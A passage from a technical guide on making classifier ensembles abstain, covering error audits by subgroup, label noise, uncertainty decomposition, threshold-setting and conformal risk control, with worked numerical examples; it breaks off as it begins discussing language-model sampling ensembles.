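| 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.7% |

Say a bank finds 10 wrong votes among 200. If it can tolerate a retained error of 10%, a high enough threshold will probably achieve it, since even the top of the interval is below 10%. If it needs 2%, raising the threshold probably won't be enough, and the bank needs a better model or better data. If it needs 5%, the sample is too small to tell.

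The same interval limits how much of the error abstaining could remove. In the example of 900 unanimous votes and 90 mistakes in total, an error rate of 2.7% to 9.0% on those votes means 25 to 81 agreed errors. Abstaining could therefore remove at most 65 mistakes, and perhaps as few as nine. With 800 labels, the range narrows to between 33 and 61 agreed errors.

The bank should then repeat the audit for each subgroup, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If unanimous votes are wrong for 20% of a group that makes up one applicant in 20, and for 4% of everyone else, the overall rate is only 4.8%. A random sample of 200 would include about ten people from that group. If one of those ten votes is wrong, the interval for the group's error rate runs from 1.8% to 40.4%, which is too wide to distinguish 4% from 20%.

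It is better to draw a fixed number from each group, such as 100, and to weight the results by group size when estimating the overall rate. Ten wrong votes among 100 give an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. Sahoo and colleagues report no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered examples. That is a sensible minimum, though the table shows that 25 examples establish little. The problem also appears in real data. On South German Credit, the smallest dataset Cooper and colleagues used, the decision trees' retained error for women averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points between test sets.

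The audit should also sample each predicted label separately. The trees on Taiwan Credit seldom predicted default, so a random sample of their confident votes would contain few default predictions. Sampling by label would show whether the mistakes were mainly missed defaults or false alarms. Some dangerous groups are defined partly by the true label, such as patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube. Auditors can't select these patients in advance, but they can sample patients without a tube whom every member classified as healthy, and check which ones have fluid.

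With 20 subgroups, about one 95% interval will miss the true rate by chance, so a group that looks bad should get a fresh sample before anyone acts on it. If the fresh sample confirms the problem, the mistakes may share a cause, such as a feature that means something different for that group. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if confident mistakes cluster in one group, the recorded labels for that group may also be biased.

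## Check for label noise

An audit of unanimous votes counts the mistakes that abstaining can't remove, but it doesn't separate those caused by bias, which a better model could reduce, from those caused by label noise, which it couldn't. Label noise also changes how the votes split, in a way that depends on where the noise is.

### How noise affects the votes

If label noise is equally common everywhere, it adds mistakes to both the abstained and the retained set. It also multiplies the gap between their error rates by 1 − 2n, according to the formula for member error. Noise of 25% therefore halves the gap, and distinguishing the smaller gap from chance takes roughly four times as many labelled examples.

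When noise varies between examples, as it usually does, its effect depends on the amount of training data. Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain record repay their loans, so the best label is "will repay" and the noise is 40%. Each ensemble member trains on a resample and predicts whichever outcome is more common in it among applicants with that record, choosing at random if tied.

| Past applicants with this record | Repaid | Defaulted | Members that predict default |
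|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 8% |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | almost none |

In every row, the vote is "will repay", and it is wrong for 40% of future applicants. With five past applicants, repeating or omitting one or two of them can reverse the majority, so a third of the members dissent. With 500, resampling barely changes the proportions, and the members are unanimous. With a threshold of 0.854, the ensemble would abstain on the first row and retain the other two. So an ensemble tends to abstain on noisy cases where data are sparse and retain them where data are plentiful.

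Sparse data also cause bias. If five applicants each repay with probability 0.6, defaults outnumber repayments about 32% of the time, and most ensemble members then predict default even though repayment is more likely.

An older training method had to allow for the same link between noise and disagreement. In *Vote-boosting ensembles*, Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2016) trained members one after another and weighted each training example by how much the earlier members disagreed about it. Emphasising the examples that split the vote worked best when few labels were wrong, but it was better to emphasise the examples on which members agreed when many were wrong.

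### Member error can fall while vote error rises

Suppose that on 800 of 1,000 examples, all members give the best possible label, but label noise means it is right only 70% of the time. The other 200 examples have no noise. On each of them, 60% of members choose the winning label, and that label is right on 90% of the 200. A random member's error rate on these split votes is therefore 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%.

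| | Examples | Member error | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 800 | 30% | 30% |
| Split votes | 200 | 42% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 32.4% | 26% |

Abstaining on the 200 split votes lowers member error from 32.4% to 30% and raises vote error from 26% to 30%. The same happened at Bank A, but a better model might have corrected some of the agreed errors there. No model using the same records can correct the 240 agreed errors here, because they are all noise.

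Abstaining on these split votes lowers member error as long as label noise on the unanimous examples is below 42%, but it lowers vote error only if that noise is below 10%.

If an abstention counts as 0.20 of a mistake, using the vote on every example gives a total of 260 mistakes. Abstaining on the split votes raises the total to 280 (240 mistakes plus 40 for abstentions), while abstaining on the unanimous votes lowers it to 180 (20 mistakes plus 160 for abstentions). The ensemble should therefore abstain on the unanimous votes, which is the opposite of what the rule prescribes.

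### What a probability can show that a vote can't

Most classifiers compute a probability before choosing a label. If every member gives the winning label a probability of 0.7, they all vote for it and the majority share is 1, the same as if they had all given it 0.99. Counting votes discards this difference in probability, which is the evidence of label noise.

*JUCAL* (2026) compares two kinds of uncertain ensemble to groups of doctors. In one group, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the other, the doctors give contradictory diagnoses. A common way to separate the two cases uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

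H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even one. The entropy of the members' average prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average = average member entropy + mutual information.

Mutual information is zero if all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Here are two ensembles of four members that both give label 1 an average probability of 0.7, with entropies in bits:

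| Probabilities for label 1 | Majority share | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

A threshold of 0.854 on the majority share abstains only in the second case, although the average prediction is equally uncertain in both.

Using the average probability instead of the vote doesn't always solve the problem. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose members give the winning label a probability of 0.7 on the noisy cases, and give 0.9 to whichever label they choose on the clean ones. The winning label's average probability is 0.70 on the noisy cases and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 on the clean ones, so a threshold on it would still abstain on the clean cases first. Average member entropy is 0.88 bits on the noisy cases and 0.47 on the clean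 ones, so abstaining where it is highest would correctly start with the noisy cases.

### The two parts are not simply noise and ignorance

Researchers usually treat average member entropy as a measure of noise ("aleatoric uncertainty") and mutual information as a measure of ignorance that more data could remove ("epistemic uncertainty"). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for selective prediction (abstaining). But several recent papers give reasons not to take the names literally.

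Part of the problem is arithmetic, because with two labels the total entropy can't exceed 1 bit. If every member gives a probability of 0.5, average member entropy is already 1 bit, so mutual information must be zero, even for a kind of case that never appeared in the training data.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a small ensemble makes a confident prediction, only a limited part of its uncertainty can be counted as ignorance rather than noise. Suppose one of two members is certain of a label and the other gives it a probability of 0.9. The average member entropy, usually read as noise, is 0.23 bits, and the mutual information, usually read as ignorance, is 0.05 bits. The "noise" is more than four times as large, although one member is certain. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with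 two labels, no other pair of members with the same average prediction could have a smaller "noise" part.

More members loosen this limit. With ten members, the entropy of the same average prediction could split into 0.10 bits of average member entropy and 0.19 bits of mutual information. The limit matters more for larger networks because they tend to be more confident. In experiments on small images, mutual information fell to about 20% of the total entropy for the largest networks.

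Bias causes a more serious problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that bias inflates the estimate of noise and is missing from the estimate of ignorance. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict a number from data that followed a sharply varying curve, with almost no noise in the steepest region. The networks failed to follow the curve there, so the estimated noise was too high. The estimated ignorance stayed low because the networks agreed. Similarly, if every linear model in an ensemble gave self-employed applicants a probability near 0.5, those applicants might look unpredictable only because the models were too simple.

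Experiments that change one source of uncertainty at a time give mixed results. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the same data. Average member entropy rose as they added data, although the noise stayed the same, perhaps because networks trained on few examples are overconfident. When they scrambled more of the labels, mutual information stayed fairly steady. They also point out that a correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that the estimates fail to separate noise from ignorance, since both often occur in the same examples.

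The effect of label noise on mutual information also depends on the training method. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and measured the ratio of the percentage change in mutual information to the percentage change in average member entropy. When they trained whole networks, the ratio was at most 0.04 for their main type of model and averaged about 0.1 for two other types. When they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a new final part of the main type, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. An organisation that builds its classifier on a pretrained network may therefore mistake label noise for ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov and colleagues (2025) in which estimates of ignorance became almost useless once the labels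 were substantially noisy.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that, if an ensemble's whole spread of predictions is calibrated, average member entropy (the noise part) equals the average real uncertainty among the inputs that the ensemble treats alike. Few organisations could show that their ensemble meets this condition. Average member entropy is still useful for choosing which unanimous examples to check first, but measuring the noise takes more labels.

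### Train members on plausible corrections

So far, "noise" has meant both outcomes that differ between people with the same record and labels that someone recorded wrongly. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the second kind. Its method builds an ensemble whose members are based on different guesses about which labels are wrong.

The method needs an assumption about how labels go wrong. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the records list 20% of the ill patients as healthy. Of every 100 patients, 60 then have a "healthy" label, and 10 of those 60 are ill. The method proceeds as follows:

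1. Switch each "healthy" label to "ill" with probability 1/6, and leave the "ill" labels alone.
2. Discard the result if the share of switched labels is too far from what the assumption implies. By default, a share of one in six may be off by at most a tenth of its value.
3. Train a model on the new labels.
4. Repeat until there are enough models.

Disagreement is the fraction of these models whose prediction differs from that of the model trained on the original labels. Computing it doesn't require the new case's label, so we can use it to decide when to abstain. With two possible labels, disagreement is the fraction of models that predict the less common label if the original model predicts the more common one, and the fraction that predict the more common label if it doesn't.

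This measure can reveal mistakes that don't show up under resampling. Suppose 55% of patients with a certain record are ill, but a fifth of those ill patients are wrongly labelled "healthy", so only 44% have an "ill" label. With plentiful data, every member trained on a resample predicts "healthy". Switching a sixth of the "healthy" labels raises the share labelled "ill" to about 53%, so nearly every model trained on the switched labels predicts "ill" and disagreement is close to 100%.

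The method can't detect unpredictable outcomes. If the two labels are equally common overall and equally likely to be wrong, switching them at random doesn't change which label is more likely for a given record, and the ensemble members stay unanimous. The results also depend on the assumed error rates, which may be hard to know.

Nagaraj and colleagues tried the method on 992 laboratory experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. An experiment counted as successful if its result was statistically significant, so some successes were flukes. Each experiment's p-value gave the chance that an experiment without a real effect would look successful. They trained a logistic regression to predict which experiments would succeed, and measured the hit rate, the fraction of experiments run that succeeded.

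When the model abstained on 20% of experiments, choosing them by disagreement gave a better hit rate than choosing them by the model's own predicted probability. The paper gives the improvement as "+10.7%" without specifying whether this is in percentage points or relative. If the hit rate started at 50%, an increase of 10.7 percentage points would raise it to 60.7%, while a relative increase of 10.7% would raise it to about 55.4%. The dataset is small, so chance may explain some of the difference.

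### Label the same examples again

Noise among the retained examples is a separate term in Rabanser and Papernot's bound on the selective-classification gap, and repeated labelling is the most direct way to measure it. Two people label each example independently, without seeing the votes or each other's answers. If each label differs from the best one with probability n, and there are only two labels, the two answers differ with probability D = 2n(1 − n). Solving for n gives

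n = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

In the example with 1,000 cases, the two answers would differ on about 42% of the unanimous cases, which gives n = 0.3, and on none of the split ones. This would show that a stricter threshold was abstaining on the wrong cases. The formula underestimates average noise if noise varies within the sample. For instance, if half the examples have no noise and half are coin flips, average noise is 25%, but D is also 25%, so the formula gives only 14.6%.

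The formula also assumes that the two people make mistakes independently. If three annotators each err independently on 20% of examples, their majority label is wrong on only 10.4%. If all three instead mislabel the same blurred images in the same way, the majority is wrong as often as each annotator, and comparing their labels doesn't reveal the errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that labelling more examples with the same number of annotators generally doesn't remove this kind of bias, and that a majority vote may not either.

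Some outcomes happen only once, so nobody can label them again. A bank can't observe the same loan twice, but it can group past applicants with nearly identical records and count how often their outcomes differ. This will overstate the noise somewhat, since the remaining differences between the records may explain some of the outcomes.

When annotators supplied the labels, an ensemble can help find the wrong ones. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) notes that practical methods for finding wrong labels mostly compare the prediction with the recorded label, while disagreement uses only the input. Examples where a unanimous vote contradicts the recorded label are therefore sensible to recheck first. But rechecking only those examples would bias the measured error rate downward, because it can remove apparent errors but never reveal new ones. The check should also include a random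 sample of examples where the vote matches the label.

### Correct the measured error rates

Wrong labels in the test set distort the abstained error u and the retained error v. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues (2021) that about 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Let e be the share of wrong test labels. With two labels, and if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes,

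measured error = e + (1 − 2e) × true error.

With e at 5%, a true u of 40% appears as 41%, while a true v of 2% appears as 6.8%. The distortion is much worse for the retained set because real mistakes are rare there. A bank that allows a retained error of 5% would reject this ensemble based on the measured 6.8%, even though its true retained error is well within the limit.

Reversing the formula gives

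true error = (measured error − e) / (1 − 2e).

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses this method to estimate true accuracy from noisy labels for groups of predictions with similar confidence. It needs only the average noise in each group, and estimating that is much easier than identifying which labels are wrong. The abstained and retained sets can serve as two such groups, and experts can estimate e for each by carefully rechecking a random sample. The correction should cover only wrongly recorded labels, not unpredictable defaults, which still cost the bank money and so belong in the error rate.

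Label noise should be estimated separately for the abstained and retained sets, because cases that split an ensemble may also be hard to label. Suppose the vote's true error is 10% on both sets, so abstaining does not lower it. If 20% of the labels are wrong in the abstained set and 2% in the retained set, the measured errors are 26% and 11.6%. An ensemble that abstains on a fifth of cases would then appear to lower its vote error from 14.5% to 11.6%, entirely because of the difference in label noise.

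The correction fails if the model has learned the same mistakes that the labels contain. Nagaraj and colleagues switched 40% of the positive labels in data on lung cancer patients to negative, which made about 20% of all the labels wrong. A logistic regression trained on these labels had an error rate of 30.0% when measured against the same labels, and 43.0% when measured against the correct ones. If the model's mistakes had been unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, the formula would have given a measured error of about 46%. Instead, they matched so often that the measured error was 13 percentage points too low, which the researchers could not have detected without correct labels.

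## Build the ensemble and set the threshold

Setting up an ensemble that abstains takes five steps:

1. Choose what differs between members.
2. Choose how many members to train.
3. Choose the score that decides when to abstain.
4. Set the threshold on labelled examples that no member saw in training.
5. Confirm the result on fresh labelled examples.

The last two steps need separate data, so the data has to be split before any training. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. In each of five rounds, they kept 1,000 of their 5,000 ultrasound images for the final test. They divided the other 4,000 into separate parts for training five networks, deciding when to stop training, calibrating the probabilities and setting the thresholds. All images of one patient should go into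 the same part, or a member may train on a near-copy of a test case. Sadib and colleagues could rule out duplicate images but not repeated patients, because the dataset doesn't identify patients.

### Choose what differs between members

An ensemble can only disagree about things that its training process varies.

| What differs | What disagreement exposes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases, by resampling | Predictions that depend on which cases someone happened to collect | Chance in training, if every member uses the same random seed |
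| Random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order | Predictions that depend on chance in training | Dependence on the particular training cases |
| Type of model | Mistakes that one type makes and another doesn't | How much each type varies when retrained, unless there are several members of each |
| Checkpoints (versions saved during one training run) | Predictions that were still changing late in the run | Other solutions that a fresh run could have reached |

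None of these exposes a mistake that comes from labels or features that all the members share.

The random seed used in training can affect predictions as much as a change in the data. Black and colleagues compared 24 networks that differed only in their seed. The networks were not unanimous on 57% of test cases in a small German credit dataset and 8.7% in a census dataset. When the networks differed only by one omitted training case, the figures were 26% and 6.3%. A bank that will retrain its model next year on new applicants, with a new seed, should vary both the seed and the training data in its ensemble. Resampling the data with a fixed seed would show only part of the change its applicants could face.

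Mixing model types can expose some bias. If linear models misjudge self-employed applicants and decision trees don't, an ensemble of both will split on those applicants. But the majority share then depends on how many models of each type the ensemble contains. With 51 trees and 50 linear models, the vote is 51–50 whenever the two types disagree, whatever probabilities the models assign to their answers.

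An ensemble of checkpoints takes little compute because it needs only one training run. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) reports excellent abstention results from checkpoints, but notes that they capture instability around one solution, whereas separate runs reach different ones. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found a related effect in language models that shared the first part of their training and then branched off. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed. The same limitation applies to ensembles that add small trained adjustments to one pretrained model.

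### Train enough members to measure the majority share

The majority share in a real ensemble is an estimate of the share in a very large one. If the true share is m, the estimate from B members has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)/B). At m = 0.854, that is 11 percentage points with ten members and 3.5 points with 101. The 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs from 60% to 98% when 9 of 10 members agree, and from 78% to 92% when 87 of 101 agree.

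With κ at 0.854, an ensemble of ten needs nine votes to return a label, and an ensemble of 101 needs 87. The table shows how often each would return the majority label.

| True majority share | Ten members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 38% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 54% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 74% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 91% | over 99.9% |

An ensemble of ten would answer almost a quarter of the cases that truly split 75–25, and abstain on about a quarter of those that split 90–10. Even 101 members can't sort cases within a few points of the threshold, but this probably does little harm, because cases so close together should have similar error rates.

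Five votes on a two-label problem can give only three majority shares (0.6, 0.8 and 1), which is too coarse for most thresholds. Advice to use five or ten members usually concerns a different goal. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) in which averaging the probabilities of five networks clearly improved on using one, and going beyond ten added little. For bootstrap resampling, Cooper and colleagues cite a recommendation of 50 to 200 resamples. An organisation that can train only a few large networks should probably average their probabilities instead of counting votes.

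### Abstain unless a test identifies the winner

Black and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a statistical test. Their selective ensemble counts the votes for the two leading labels and calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly in either direction. If this probability is at most α, usually 0.05, the ensemble returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. On any given case, the chance that it returns a different label from the one a very large ensemble would choose is at most α.

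The majority this test requires depends heavily on the number of members:

| Members | Votes needed to pass the test at α = 0.05 | Votes needed for κ = 0.854 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 5 |
| 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 18 |
| 101 | 61 (60%) | 87 |
| 1,001 | about 533 (53%) | 855 |

An ensemble of five members always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625 if members vote at random, which is above the threshold. As members are added, a narrower majority is enough to avoid abstaining. On the German credit data, abstention fell from 29% of cases with 10 networks to 16.5% with 20.

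Cooper and colleagues object that the test may reliably identify a winner that has only a slim majority. With 101 members, a 61–40 vote passes the test, yet a model drawn from the ensemble would be wrong on at least 40% of such cases. The objection is strong if the organisation deploys a single model. But Black and colleagues want separately trained ensembles to give the same person the same answer, which they distinguish from predicting the true label. Their method achieved this in their tests, where they found no case on which two selective ensembles of ten or more members returned different labels.

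An organisation that uses the vote needs to know how often narrow votes are wrong, and this can be calculated from Black and colleagues' published accuracies. On German credit, ensembles of 20 networks were right on 74.7% of cases when they always answered. When they abstained on 16.5% of cases, they gave a right answer on 66.4% of all cases. So the vote would have been right on about half of the abstained cases (8.3 of every 16.5). The same calculation gives a vote error of 42% to 50% on the abstained cases in six of their seven datasets, always higher than on the retained cases. Abstaining therefore lowered the vote's error, but often only slightly, because the ensembles abstained so rarely. On the census data, the error fell from 15.8% to 15.0%.

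An ensemble can also test whether the true majority share exceeds κ instead of one half. With κ at 0.75 and a one-sided 5% test, 84 votes out of 101 are enough to pass. An ensemble of ten could never pass, because a case with a true share of 0.75 produces a unanimous vote 5.6% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

### Votes, averaged probabilities, or one model's confidence

Averaging the members' probabilities keeps information that voting discards, such as low confidence across all members, but it may not change the results much in practice. Cooper and colleagues tried this with their 101-member ensembles and saw no major difference.

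A score that measures only disagreement can do worse than one that also includes each member's own uncertainty. Sadib and colleagues set their abstention threshold on mutual information, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. They then found that the variance of the predictions and a score based on the highest predicted probability both ranked errors better than mutual information did, although no score was best for every medical outcome they measured.

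A single model's confidence costs least. In *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, it beat agreement between checkpoints on queries where several similar objects could be meant, but the order reversed on the 1,759 queries with only one object of the right kind. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

| Queries | Agreement between checkpoints | Final model's probability |
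|---|---|---|
| One possible object | 0.868 | 0.843 |
| Several possible objects | 0.709 | 0.747 |

Members from separate training runs might have done better than these checkpoints, which all came from one run.

To test how much information about errors each confidence score lacked, Rabanser and Papernot trained an extra model to predict the loss on each example. If the extra model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the score lacks useful information. On CIFAR-10, the easier of two photograph datasets, the extra model added little to any method. On CIFAR-100, it added a lot to single networks, with or without temperature scaling, but not to an ensemble of five. A single model's confidence may therefore be enough for an easy task but not for a harder one.

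Combining scores can also help. For language models, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a score for disagreement between models to one for disagreement among a single model's answers usually lowered the error rate on the retained answers. Once the ensemble is built, computing several scores on the same labelled examples takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to choose one in advance.

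### Would one larger model do as well?

The computing power that trains several networks could train one larger network instead. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the larger network brings the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four small image classifiers with one wider network that performed equally well on CIFAR-10. For each image, they measured how much each option improved on the predicted probabilities of a single small network. The ensemble and the wider network mostly improved predictions for the same images. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81, about as high as the researchers would expect between two ensembles or between two large networks.

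Abe and colleagues also found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but only as much as the members' individual uncertainty would predict. This suggests that disagreement adds little information beyond each network's own probabilities. They caution that their results cover neural networks and may not apply to random forests. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single model to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

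The best recent evidence for ensembles comes from language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) held the training data fixed and compared enlarging a single model with adding ensemble members that differed only in their random seed. In the fitted curves, the ensemble's loss approached a lower limit than the single model's. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model of training. If P is the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly, the theorem's formula implies that five members of size P/2 can beat every single model between P/2 and P in size, even if each single model's training is stopped at the best point.

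Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. They divided a language model's avoidable loss into a visible part, which averaging the members removes, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. For one family of models, their fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger shrinks the visible part by about 30% and the invisible part by about 45%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models, though the share depends on an estimate of how much loss is unavoidable. Most of their ensembles had a higher loss than one model with the same total number of parameters, but the gap narrowed with size.

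All of this evidence from language models concerns the loss of the averaged prediction, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better choice of cases to abstain on. An organisation deciding between the two should compare the errors on the cases each one retains, at the same coverage and with the same amount of compute.

### Draw the risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the retained error at each level of coverage. You can draw the curve by sorting the labelled examples by score, then calculating the coverage and retained error at every possible threshold. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the analysis of this trade-off between coverage and error to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

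The table below shows invented results for a 101-member ensemble voting on 1,000 labelled examples. The upper limit is the top of the 95% Wilson interval for the retained error. In the last column, each abstention counts as 0.20 of a mistake.

| Votes required | Coverage | Wrong votes retained | Retained error | Upper limit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 135 | 13.5% | 15.8% | 135 |
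| 61 | 90% | 93 | 10.3% | 12.5% | 113 |
| 71 | 82% | 67 | 8.2% | 10.2% | 103 |
| 81 | 74% | 49 | 6.6% | 8.6% | 101 |
| 87 | 68% | 40 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 104 |
| 96 | 56% | 26 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 114 |
| 101 | 40% | 20 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 140 |

The best threshold depends on what the organisation needs. With a penalty of 0.20 per abstention, requiring 81 votes gives the lowest total penalty, but the totals for 71 and 87 are so close that chance could easily explain the differences. If staff can review 320 cases in every 1,000, the ensemble should require 87 votes. If a contract limits the retained error to 7%, only the 96-vote threshold keeps the upper limit of the plausible error below 7%, and it answers just 56% of cases. Requiring 81 votes appears to meet the contract, but the true error at that threshold could plausibly be 8.6%.

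Raising the threshold from 96 votes to a unanimous vote increases the error rate on the retained examples from 4.6% to 5.0%. The stricter threshold removes another 160 examples, and the ensemble is wrong on only six of them. Their error rate of 3.75% is below the 4.6% average, so removing them raises the average.

### What a guarantee on the threshold covers

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that limits the expected loss on future cases. In its original form, the loss must lie between 0 and 1 and never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Given n labelled examples, the method picks the least strict threshold at which

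(total loss on the n examples) / (n + 1) ≤ α − 1/(n + 1).

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This works for the number of mistakes divided by all cases, including abstentions, because abstaining more never adds a mistake. The method can fail arbitrarily badly for a loss that sometimes rises with more abstention, so it can't safely limit the retained error, which can rise when the ensemble abstains on a case it would have got right.

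Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such losses. For abstention, the rule is to take the least strict threshold at which the error on the retained labelled examples is at most α. The guarantee then depends on how stable that threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when someone removes any one example. The extra error to allow for is

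β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where E[K] is the average of K over possible datasets. With α = 0.10 and 1,000 examples, β is about 0.5 percentage points if E[K] is 3, and 9 points if it is 50. The threshold is stable if the error falls steeply through α, and unstable if the curve runs nearly flat close to α. A score that ranks errors badly can therefore make the guarantee almost useless.

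The margin on the retained error is β divided by the coverage, because the loss in the proof is an average over all cases, including the abstained ones. Angelopoulos adds β alone. At 50% coverage, a β of 0.5 points allows 1 point of extra error among the retained cases.

In a test on ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 labelled examples and aimed for 90% accuracy on the retained images. Resampling the examples gave an estimated β of 0.006. The uncorrected rule was just under 90% accurate, and a version that allowed for β was just over. Nobody has yet proved that this way of estimating β is reliable in general.

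Suppose β is also 0.006 in the table above, and the limit is 7%. At 74% coverage the margin is 0.8 points, so the measured error would have to be 6.2% or less, and a threshold of 81 votes fails. At 68% coverage the error would have to be 6.1% or less, and a threshold of 87 votes passes. The proof assumes that no two examples have the same score, but 101 votes on two labels give only 51 possible scores. Breaking ties by the members' average probability would mostly solve this.

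The guarantee limits the average error over the sets of labelled examples the organisation might have drawn. The error at the threshold chosen from its own set could still exceed the limit. An older method, Learn-then-Test, keeps the error within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It was much more cautious on ImageNet and answered fewer cases. Learn-then-Test suits a contractual limit better, while the average guarantee may be enough for an organisation that sets many thresholds.

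An ensemble may return a set of possible labels for each retained case. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that choosing which cases to retain can then break exchangeability, because the labelled examples helped to set the threshold and the new case didn't. Their exact method recalculates the threshold with each new case included. A version that needs less computation reuses one threshold and gives a high-probability guarantee. If there are only two possible labels, though, a set that contains both is no more useful than an abstention.

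### Signs that abstaining has failed

Most failures show up in the risk–coverage curve or in a comparison with fresh data:

- **The curve is flat.** The score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and abstaining only reduces coverage.
- **The error rises as coverage falls.** The ensemble is abstaining on its easier cases. If this happens only at the strictest thresholds, members may be agreeing on mistakes, and an audit of unanimous votes can check.
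- **The gain is no larger than random abstention could produce.** In the table, random abstention at 74% coverage would leave an average error of 13.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The actual error of 6.6% is far outside that range. A fall of one point wouldn't be.
- **The threshold works only on the data used to choose it.** Suppose the vote is wrong on 10% of cases at every majority share, so abstaining can't help. If a strict threshold retains 50 test examples, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Someone who tries several thresholds on the test set and reports the best could easily announce an error of 6%.
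- **One threshold covers easy and hard cases together.** In *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, all the checkpoints agreed on 60% of the easy queries but only 18% of the hard ones. A threshold set on the combined data would mostly retain easy queries and could look safe while failing on the hard ones. The paper recommends setting it on the hard queries alone.

The error rate on fresh data normally differs somewhat from the rate on the data used to set the threshold, especially when the error limit is low. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) found that thresholds missed small targets by a larger proportion than large ones. Chance alone would produce this pattern. Among 500 retained examples, a true error rate of 10% means 50 mistakes, give or take about seven, while a rate of 1% means five, give or take about two. At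 1%, the typical deviation is therefore more than 40% of the true rate, so a bank that needs a 1% error rate must label far more examples than one that can accept 10%.

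## Language models: repeated samples and panels

Few organisations can train 101 large language models, but anyone can build an ensemble by asking one model the same question 50 times. A language model draws each piece of its answer at random from a probability distribution, so its answers can differ. Each answer counts as a member of the ensemble, and the most common one becomes the ensemble's answer. The alternative is a panel, in which several separately trained models each answer once.

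Repeated samples reveal one model's sampling variance, and a panel can also reveal a bias that its members don't share. Suppose a model answers B 90% of the time on a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C. About 90% of its samples will be B however many the user draws, but a panel would split if its other members usually answered C.

The guarantees for a single model apply directly when an organisation deploys a single sampled answer, because that answer is one more draw from the same distribution. As with ordinary classifiers, the guarantees don't cover the vote.

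### How much of a model's error is variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of several language models' total error came from variance rather than bias. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each of these questions they collected 30 answers, three for each of ten prompts containing different example questions.

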